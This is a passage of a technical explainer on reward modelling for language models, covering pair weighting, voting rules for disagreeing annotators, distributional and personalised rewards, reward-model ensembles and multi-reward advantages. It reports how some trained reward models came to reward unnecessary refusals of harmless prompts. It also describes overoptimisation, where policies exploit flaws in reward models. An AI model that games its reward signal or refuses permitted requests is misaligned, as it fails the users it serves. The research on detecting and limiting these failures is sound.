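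The weights did more than penalise length, since their correlation with the difference in word count was only −0.23. In a single run, weights based on length alone lowered easy-split accuracy by 41 points and raised hard-split accuracy by 30, leaving the model biased towards short responses. Its RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points. The length rule was not tuned, so a milder version might have done better.

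The largest side effect was on prompts that look alarming but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these prompts is an answer, and the incorrect one is a refusal. Accuracy on the easy version fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Because each weight belongs to a specific pair, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause of the drop in accuracy. They found 2,112 training pairs, under 3% of the data, in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred response was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% of them had negative weights. A negative weight reverses a pair's label, so the new model was trained on hundreds of pairs that rewarded unnecessary refusals. Setting the weights of all 2,112 pairs back to 1 reduced the drop in accuracy from 44 points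 to 13 and preserved the gain on the hard split.

Separate targets for each domain also prevented most of the damage, with a drop of only 1.7 points on the same prompts. But this version lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, and the share of reversed labels rose to 18%.

Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs, and every new target requires another training run. Reusing the weights spreads that compute over several models. The weights raised accuracy on the hard split by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Weights learned on one family of models may therefore be a poor fit for another.

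### The trusted set as the new standard

With both methods, the result depends on whether the trusted set or benchmark covers everything that matters, rather than on whether the training labels are right. When Driss and colleagues tune weights on science and coding, a comparison between two poems counts only for its effect on those two subjects. If the trusted annotators also favoured longer answers, the weights would preserve that bias, and the loss on the trusted set would still fall, which would look like progress.

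A skill that the target leaves out can collapse, as happened on harmless prompts. The three-way target combined all the domains, so gains on chat and mathematics could offset the losses from unnecessary refusals, and the problem was visible only in a breakdown by category.

Tuning the weights of training pairs can also overfit the trusted set. With the full Arena data and the 3,000 expert comparisons as the trusted set, the first few weight updates improved the held-out loss, but further updates improved only the loss on the trusted set. Driss and colleagues saw the same overfitting in two of the mixtures with bot votes. With 155,577 training pairs, each with its own weight, and only 3,000 trusted comparisons, many combinations of weights can fit the trusted set by chance.

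The evidence for patterning has a related weakness. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and its strength, so they describe it as a validation benchmark, not a fully held-out test. Scores on RewardBench 2 fell for both versions.

A practitioner who learns weights needs three separate sets of trusted comparisons: one to tune the weights, one to decide when to stop, and one for a single final test. The final set should come from a different source and include the kinds of prompts the tuning set lacks. If accuracy improves on the tuning set but not on the final set, equal weights with the plain loss are the safer choice.

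## Combining the judgments of people who disagree

Corrections for label errors don't help when disagreement comes from differences in taste. A reward model still gives each response a single score, so it has to combine the annotators' judgments. Pooling everyone's comparisons in one Bradley–Terry loss amounts to applying a voting rule, and the highest-scoring response may not be the one most people rank first.

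Suppose annotators compare three responses to the same prompt, and 60% rank A over B over C, while 40% rank B over C over A. The table shows how many annotators prefer the response in each row to the one in each column. The last column is the Borda score, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a random alternative.

| Response | Over A | Over B | Over C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
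| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B has the highest Borda score even though 60% of the annotators ranked A first. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on all these comparisons also gives B the highest reward.

### Why pooled comparisons produce a Borda ranking

Let D(y) be response y's share of the pool from which the pairs are drawn, and P(y ≻ z) the share of annotators who prefer y to z. With unlimited comparisons, the Bradley–Terry loss for the prompt is

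L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z D(y) D(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))

If the model can give each response any reward, independently of the others, the derivative with respect to r(y) is

D(y) Σ_z D(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]

This is zero at the optimum, so

Σ_z D(z) P(y ≻ z) = Σ_z D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is the Borda score of y, counting a comparison of y with itself as a tie. The right side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with r(y). A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the last equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo.

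In the example, the optimal rewards are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. These rewards imply that 42% of people prefer A to B and 78% prefer A to C, but the true figure is 60% in both cases. The two errors cancel in A's average, which is all that the optimum has to match.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove the result in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) for any "hidden context", meaning information that affects the labels but that the reward model doesn't receive. Examples include the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator followed and the day of the week. They add a small penalty on large rewards to guarantee that an optimum exists.

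The Borda ranking depends on which responses are in the pool and on their shares of it. In this example, A beats B by 60% to 40% when C is absent. B wins once C makes up more than 20% of the pool, even though everyone ranks C below B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

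### Majority labels and the case for Borda

Many developers collect several labels for each pair of responses and keep only the majority choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these majority labels applies the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. For example, if response A beats B and C, and B beats C, the rule ranks A first, B second and C third.

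The difference arises because majority labels discard the size of each majority, so B's unanimous win over C counts no more than A's 60% win. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent demographic groups in the training data.

Borda's choice of B in the example is a reasonable compromise, because 40% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring responses that are broadly acceptable over those that please a narrow majority and annoy everyone else. The usual criticism is that it rewards blandness, since a distinctive joke that half the readers love and half hate can lose to one that nobody minds.

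Borda can also rank responses in the same order as average utility, where utility is how much a response is worth to a person. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings match if people's utilities vary around each response's average independently and in the same way for every response. Polarising responses break this condition because opinions of them vary more.

### Near-duplicate responses

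Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and the number of versions can change which answer wins. Suppose the pool of answers contains three versions of A, three of B and one of C. C's share is 14%, so A wins. Adding another paraphrase of C raises its share to 25% and makes B the winner, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a training method robust if adding a response very close to an existing one barely changes any reward. They prove that the standard loss lacks this property and propose a weighted version that has it:

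−Σ_y Σ_z w(y) w(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ_y w(y) r(y)²

The weight w(y) is the share of all possible responses that are closer to y than to any other response in the dataset. The second term penalises large rewards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights by placing responses in a square with sides of length 1. Responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a new response is added at (0.9, 1), it gets a weight of 0.395, and the weight of its neighbour at (1, 1) falls to 0.025. The other two weights change little, to 0.34 and 0.24. The method is robust because near-duplicates share a weight between them and, if people's rewards vary smoothly, also win about equally often.

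Weighting makes the result more stable, but it does not determine whether A or B should win. If the three answers in the example cover equally large regions, each gets a third of the weight no matter how many paraphrases the pool contains, so B always wins.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates moved the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard loss, but the averages stayed about the same under the weighted loss. The test shows that the problem can occur, but the researchers designed the dataset to produce it and draw no conclusion about how common it is. The weights also depend on how the practitioner chooses to measure the distance between two texts.

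### When the model reverses a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one response to another, the Borda count always ranks the preferred one higher. A real reward model may not, because all its scores come from the same parameters, so training can't adjust one score without affecting the others.

Suppose three groups of equal size judge five responses. The reward model can only score each response with a fixed weighted sum of four features. One feature is accuracy, and each of the others is a style feature that only one group cares about.

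| Response | Accuracy | Style 1 | Style 2 | Style 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flashy 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Flashy 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Flashy 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Each group scores a response by adding its accuracy to three times the group's own style feature. All three groups therefore prefer the careful response to the plain one, but for each flashy response, two of the three groups prefer it to both.

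Because the groups mirror one another, the best fit gives the three style features equal weight, and they cancel out in every flashy response. The flashy responses still win two-thirds of their comparisons with the careful and plain ones, and the fit can account for this only by giving accuracy a negative weight, about −0.25. The careful response then scores about −0.25 and the plain one 0, even though every annotator prefers the careful one.

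Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 proof that linear reward models can contradict a preference all annotators share, under a broad family of losses that includes the Bradley–Terry and hinge losses. Later work extended the proof to richer models. These proofs show that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Large reward models also learn their own features, which gives them more ways to avoid the conflict. A simple check is to compare the model's ranking with the annotators' on held-out pairs where all of them agreed.

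### Comparisons hide how much people care

Suppose 60% of people give response A a utility of 0.5 and response B a utility of 0.4, while the other 40% give A 0 and B 1. B has the higher average utility, 0.64 compared with 0.30 for A. But if everyone always chooses the response they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons.

Inconsistent choices reveal more about how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose each person chooses A over B with probability σ(β(u_A − u_B)), where u_A and u_B are that person's utilities and β measures how reliably choices follow them. At β = 5, the 60% of people who slightly prefer A choose it only 62% of the time, and the 40% who strongly prefer B almost never choose A, so A wins just 38% of the comparisons. At β = 50, nearly everyone chooses the option they prefer, so A wins 60% and the strength of the minority's preference no longer shows.

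Picking A in that case yields less than half of the utility available, a ratio of 0.64/0.30, or about 2.1. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the worst such ratio over all possible populations, with utilities between 0 and 1 and unlimited data. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. They prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

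(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

This is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. For large β it is about β/2.

Nash learning, an alternative to reward models described below, achieves this limit. When β is large, the distortion of pooled Bradley–Terry training is at least about β, which is twice the limit. It is at most a constant times β². The gap widens when the policy has to stay close to a reference model, as it usually does. Nash learning's guarantee still holds in that case, but the distortion of both pooled training and direct preference optimisation can grow exponentially with β, or be unbounded if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

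These bounds describe the worst possible population and may be a poor guide to a typical one. In the earlier example with C, B has the higher average utility if people value their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0. Borda then picks B, but Nash learning doesn't.

Collecting more data from each person can solve the problem, though simply adding more data of the same kind doesn't. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the different types of preference and how common each is. The time people take to decide may also indicate how much they care.

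### How reward models score contested pairs

Reward models might still do little harm if they gave nearly equal scores to the two responses in a contested pair. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two datasets that record individual votes. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases with only ties or slight preferences.

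Most of these disagreements were not mistakes. In a hand-checked sample, people differed over how long the answer should be in 38% of the contested MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In about a fifth of each, the prompt was open to more than one reading. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. (A pair can have several causes.)

The reward models scored pairs of responses that annotators disagreed about much like pairs they agreed on. A regression model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings gave the two responses scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. A policy trained on these scores would get almost as much reward for taking one side of a dispute as for giving an answer that everyone prefers.

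Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each model's output identified strongly contested pairs. Their measure is the probability that the output ranks a random contested pair as more divisive than a random other pair, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Reward model | MultiPref, accuracy | MultiPref, detection | HelpSteer2, accuracy | HelpSteer2, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
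| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, wins and losses only | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, with ties and strength | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Distribution over ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Training on every annotator's label made no meaningful difference. In theory, when annotators split evenly between two responses, the model should give both the same score, but that requires many votes on each pair and a score for each response that can be set independently. Predicting a distribution of scores instead of a single score helped, although even the best model was far from reliable.

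*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows the predicted distribution of scores to have several peaks. On HelpSteer2, distributions with several peaks were more common for examples on which people disagreed more strongly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts the votes on each pair into a soft label and predicts a mean and a standard deviation.

Some disagreements disappear once the question is clearer. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, note that annotators agree on only about 65% of comparisons when the user's identity and goals are missing. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor asked it. They propose stating this context first and then judging the responses within it. Other labels may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026)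 argues that some annotators have no stable view on a pair and answer because the task requires it. Asking the same person twice before applying any voting rule would help identify these cases.

### Alternatives to a single pooled score

The table shows the results of applying seven methods to the example with A, B and C, assuming that each method learns people's preferences correctly. A person's first, second and third choices again have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.

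| Method | Data needed | Choice in the example | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | Any comparisons | B | Broad acceptability matters most |
| Majority labels | Several labels per pair | A | The majority decides, however small |
| Distributional scores, ranked by their low end | Any comparisons | B | Avoid what some people strongly dislike |
| Personal rewards | Several comparisons per person | A for 60% of people, B for 40% | People should get what they prefer |
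| Maximin over groups | Groups with comparable scores | A a third of the time, B two-thirds | The worst-off group comes first, whatever its size |
| Calibrated set of reward models, sampled at random | The split of opinion on each pair | A 60% of the time, B 40% | Views should appear in proportion to their support |
| Nash learning | Any comparisons | A | No rival should be able to win a majority |

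### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues replace the single score with a distribution of scores, which represents how the value of a response varies with the hidden context. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the loss on a pair is

−log Φ( [μ(preferred) − μ(rejected)] / √[s(preferred)² + s(rejected)²] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second, categorical version predicts a probability for each of several fixed score levels. Both learn from ordinary comparisons.

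The main experiment used Anthropic's public comparisons. Annotators had judged half of them by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the reward models' training data didn't show which. The two aims conflict on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak above a safe one, and how accurately it predicted helpfulness labels on ordinary prompts. In the rows marked "low end", they ranked responses by the 1% quantile, the score that a response falls below only 1% of the time.

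| Labels and model | Prefers harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, mean and variance, low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, categorical, low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each answer by the low end of its distribution. When they used average scores instead, both distributional models preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did. Using the low end works because an answer that is helpful but harmful has a wide distribution, with some very low scores. It would also penalize a good answer that a small minority dislikes. The experiment tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how a policy trained on these scores would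 behave.

The distributions also help to detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores the response text explains. In the mean-and-variance model, it explained 89% for the helpfulness labels, 77% for the harmlessness labels and 53% for the two together. A drop like this when datasets are combined suggests that their annotators were judging by different standards.

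### Personal rewards

A distribution shows that people disagree, but not what a particular user wants. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train a second network, the encoder, to read a few comparisons from one person and summarise them as a vector z. The reward is then r(y, z), so the same response can have different scores for different people. Training maximises

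E[log σ(r(preferred, z) − r(rejected, z))] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

where q(z) is the encoder's distribution over z for that person and p(z) is a fixed prior. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are and stops the encoder from simply memorising each person.

Poddar and colleagues simulated users with the ratings in UltraFeedback. With two types of user, one choosing by helpfulness and the other by honesty, a small GPT-2 model predicted 74.7% of choices correctly, while the Bradley–Terry and distributional models predicted about 50%. A single score can hardly do better than chance when two types of user are opposed and there is no information about which one is asking. With four types, the GPT-2 model predicted 61.5% of choices correctly, the Bradley–Terry model 53.5% and the distributional model 52.9%. The gains on real users would probably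 be smaller, because the tests left out pairs on which all the simulated users agreed.

Comparisons don't fix the scale of the reward r(y, z), so it can vary far more for one person than for another. Poddar and colleagues solve this by replacing the reward with the probability that the person would prefer the response to a random alternative, which is a Borda score for one person.

Personal rewards avoid compromise, but only where one person's answer doesn't affect anyone else. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold.

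### Groups and sets of reward models

Maximin training looks for the policy π that does best for the group it serves worst:

max over π of min over g of E[r_g(y)]

where r_g is the reward model for group g and y is a response from the policy. It resembles worst-group training, with people grouped by their preferences instead of examples grouped by their features. *Hidden Consensus* places MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, among the group-aware objectives for diverse preferences.

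In the example, always giving B yields 0.5 for the larger group and 1 for the smaller one. Giving A a third of the time and B otherwise yields 0.67 for both. The result would be the same if the smaller group were 1% of the population, so choosing this mix regardless of group size is a strong commitment to equality between groups.

Taking the minimum also requires comparing scores between groups, but the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine the overall level of each group's scores. A practitioner has to put the scores on a common scale first, and the choice of scale can determine which group the policy favours.

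Halpern and colleagues fit a small set of reward models that is calibrated, meaning that the models' combined choices match the population's. If 60% of people prefer A to B, models with 60% of the total weight should too. The method doesn't require predefined groups. Once the models are fitted, the system can pick one at random for each answer, show several answers at once, or let users choose. Picking at random preserves minority views, but each user sometimes gets an answer suited to people with different preferences.

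### Nash learning from human feedback

Giving each response a single score can't always reproduce majority preferences, because scores put responses in order and majority preferences can form a cycle. If three equally large groups rank the responses A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

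Nash learning drops the score and compares whole policies. It looks for

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a person prefers a response from π to one from π′. The solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the cycle, it gives each response a third of the probability. If one response beats all the others by a majority, as A does in the running example, it gets all the probability. In practice, the policy trains against earlier versions of itself, with a model that predicts the winner of each pair.

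The method needs only ordinary comparisons and has the best possible guarantee on average utility, but it can ignore a large minority. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another, the first always wins. Exact duplicates don't affect the result, but near-duplicates can, no matter how similar they are.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. Within each group, no fixed mix of responses is much more popular than the final policy. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over responses for each group. For each user, it combines the distributions of that user's groups and updates them from a single comparison. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it doubles if the smallest group is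 half the size.

Unlike maximin, this method compares each group's result with the best that a single mix of responses could do for that group, so a group that is hard to please can't dominate the objective. In a test with human ratings of only four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08 (roughly 93% of the utility available to it), compared with 1.28 (roughly 78%) for ordinary Nash learning. The method requires knowing each user's groups both in training and in use.

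Many of these methods depend on knowing how each annotator voted, but developers often discard that information. Reducing a dataset to one majority label per pair fixes majority voting as the rule. Developers can keep the choice of voting rule open by recording every vote with an anonymous annotator identifier and collecting several comparisons from each person.

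## Turning several reward scores into a policy update

A policy update needs one advantage for each sampled response, but a response may have several scores. Several reward models may score the same quality, or separate models may score helpfulness, safety and length. The advantage also depends on the other responses to the same prompt, and each update adds up the contributions of many prompts. Training therefore needs separate rules for aggregating across scores, responses and prompts.

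### Several reward models for one quality

A single reward model overrates some responses, and policy training tends to find them because it searches for high scores. This usually leads to overoptimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the true quality of the responses rises for a time and then falls. An ensemble, a set of reward models that all judge the same attribute, offers some protection because when one model overrates a response, the others may not.

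Suppose three reward models give response A scores of 5, 5 and −4, and give response B a score of 1.5 each.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1.5 | A |
| Median | 5 | 1.5 | A |
| Minimum | −4 | 1.5 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | −7 | 1.5 | B |

B should rank higher if the third model gave A a low score because of a false claim that the other two models failed to detect, but A should if that low score was a mistake. Using the minimum or the penalised mean assumes that overrating a response does more harm than underrating one, which is reasonable when training pushes the policy toward overrated responses.

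The penalised mean is

R = mean(r) − λ · variance(r)

and the right λ depends on the scale of the scores, because the variance is in squared units. B wins here for any λ above 0.028. If all the scores were ten times as large, it would win for any λ above 0.0028.

Taking the minimum can also let one reward model decide the ranking just because its scores are lower. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so each model can have its own constant added to all of them. If one model gives two responses 10 and 11, and another gives them 1 and 0, the minimum scores are 1 and 0, and the second model decides the ranking. The mean avoids this problem because a constant shifts both responses' scores equally. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes the level by adding a small penalty to the reward-model loss, η · [r(preferred)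 + r(rejected)]², which pulls the two scores in each pair towards a total of zero.

### How much ensembles help

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. They trained ensembles of five much smaller models on its preferences, using the same data but different random seeds. In one version, they made 25% of the labels wrong. For each prompt, they picked the response with the highest ensemble score from up to 12,500 candidates, then scored it with the large model.

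Compared with a typical single reward model, the ensembles improved the final score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the penalised mean showed no overoptimisation, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. In PPO training, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for departing from the starting policy eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large to eliminate it, which noticeably reduced performance.

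Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version five times on human preference data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. A policy could therefore learn very different behavior from reward models with nearly equal held-out accuracy.

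The chosen summary of an online post beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a typical single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble whose members had separate pretraining runs. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores, which was usually the best way to combine them or close to it. Taking the minimum score was generally worse, though cautious rules did slightly better for summaries when the reward models were small.

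The two studies may differ on the mean because one searched much harder than the other. Eisenstein and colleagues picked from at most 64 responses, while Coste and colleagues picked from up to 12,500, and the mean failed there when a quarter of the labels were wrong. A longer search is more likely to find a response that one member overrates enough to raise the average. The mean is a reasonable default for moderate optimisation, but a cautious rule is more useful when the search is intense or the labels are poor.

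### Errors that every member shares

No rule in the table helps if all three models give a bad response a score of 5. Eisenstein and colleagues found five patterns of this kind, even in ensembles with separate pretraining:

- When they trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers in the form of a list rose to about 50%. It was about 8% among both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data.
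- Summaries trained on human preferences became twice as long.
- The same summaries also copied about twice as much text from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- They also contained fewer numbers, which leaves less that could be wrong.

Averaging over reward models cancels only the errors that differ between them, just as averaging over annotators does. Systematic errors that the models share, like the length bias in preference data, remain. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the models in an ensemble tend to disagree on close calls but can agree on responses unlike anything in their training data, and policy training produces such responses.

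A practitioner can look for shared errors by plotting length, formatting and copying alongside the reward. The final evaluation should also come from a different source, because in these experiments a language model that had not seen the preference data detected more overoptimisation than a larger reward model trained on that data.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one reward model with three output layers, so the members shared nearly all their parameters. This performed similarly to three full models, again as scored by a larger reward model. However, *UMM-RM* (2025), which combines several expert sub-networks in one reward model, cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted exploitation better than ensembles of output layers. That fits the earlier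 evidence, since members that share fewer parameters can differ more in their mistakes.

### Combining different qualities

When the scores measure different qualities, disagreement between them is not a sign of error. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum, Σₖ wₖrₖ, which lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, for example, a response that scores 4 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness gets the same total as one that scores 1.5 for both.

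Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace each score r with

log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference response that is good enough. If both references are zero, the first response now has a total of −0.02 − 1.31 = −1.33, and the second has −0.20 − 0.20 = −0.40. The balanced response wins.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a person prefers the response to the reference. If the judgments of each quality are independent for a given response, the probability that it is preferred on every quality is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. In the example, the probabilities are 26% and 67%.

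The logarithm also suits the way policies are usually trained. Suppose training maximises the average of a reward u minus γ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy π₀. The best policy is then

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(u(y)/γ)

If u is the logarithm of a probability and γ is 1, training multiplies each response's original probability by its chance of being good enough in every respect.

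The transform also reduces the benefit of raising a score that is already high. Its slope at a score r, with the reference at zero, is σ(−r), the same factor that weights pairs in reward-model training. The slope is 0.73 at −1 and 0.018 at 4, so a small improvement in the low score increases the transformed score about forty times as much as the same improvement in the high one. This also limits overoptimisation. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training on the raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by ten, even though a reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably. With the transform, the factor is 1.01.

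For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as reference responses. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting policy and used the 85th percentile of their scores as the reference score. Subtracting a reference score for the same prompt also removes the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores.

They trained a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum improved the two qualities together more than the plain sum at every penalty strength they tried. The plain sum usually lost on one quality or the other, and its results got worse as the policy moved far from its starting point. One of their measures favours the transform because it counted a response as helpful only if it beat the 85th percentile, the same bar used in the training objective. But when they trained for one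 quality at a time, a language model that compared responses without this bar also picked the transform's responses more often.

The method can fail in two ways. When a reward r is far below its reference r_ref, log σ(r − r_ref) is almost the same as r − r_ref, so if the policy rarely reaches the reference, the method behaves almost like the plain sum. The independence assumption also fails when two reward models measure nearly the same thing, so the total counts that quality twice.

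### Normalising the total and normalising each reward

If a prompt has G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, GRPO gives response i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation within the group. With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them up and apply this formula to the total.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that this loses information. Suppose each prompt has two responses and there are two yes-or-no rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are exactly the same, although the better response now meets both criteria instead of one. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1. Dividing by G would give −1 and 1 in both cases.)

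Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding:

Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖ · (rᵢₖ − meanₖ) / stdₖ

Totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

GDPO can still give the same advantage to responses with different rewards. For example, if three responses have rewards of 1, 1, 0 for one criterion and 0, 0, 1 for the other, and the criteria have equal weights, all three advantages are zero because the two sets of normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel. The GDPO paper uses this example but claims that the advantages would be non-zero.

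Liu, Dong and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME questions, with the share of responses over the limit in parentheses.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
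| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Both methods made the responses much shorter and lost some accuracy, but GDPO lost less. Across five test sets and three models, GDPO was more accurate in 10 of 15 comparisons and had fewer over-long responses in all 15. In a coding test with three rewards, pass rates were about equal, but on all four test sets GDPO produced fewer over-long responses and fewer bugs.

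GDPO's consistent gain on length may come partly from the extra weight it gives to rare violations. Suppose 8 of 16 responses are correct and one of the wrong ones exceeds the length limit. Exceeding the limit lowers that response's advantage by 1.6 under GRPO and by 4.1 under GDPO, before the batch rescaling. The penalty is larger under GDPO because it normalises each reward separately, which magnifies any criterion that nearly all the responses meet.

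In a test on tool use, GDPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. But the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. GDPO put them on the same scale, so a larger weight on the format reward might have achieved part of the same gain.

Other projects that train with several rewards have since adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent. *APE* (2026), which trains models to improve prompts for image generators, switches from GRPO to GDPO when a vision-language model scores an output on several test points. Lists of criteria like these, often called rubrics, produce many tied totals, since a response can pass seven of ten criteria in 120 different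 ways.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports a failure with a similar method. Verma normalised five rewards separately for a search agent, and none of four attempts matched the best run with a single combined reward. Verma argues that the separate signals partly cancelled because the rewards were correlated, since an agent that searches more also tends to support its answers better and cost more. This is weak evidence against GDPO, because one attempt ran out of memory, another was unstable, and Verma presents the method as distinct from GDPO, though it shares the central step.

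### Making one reward depend on another

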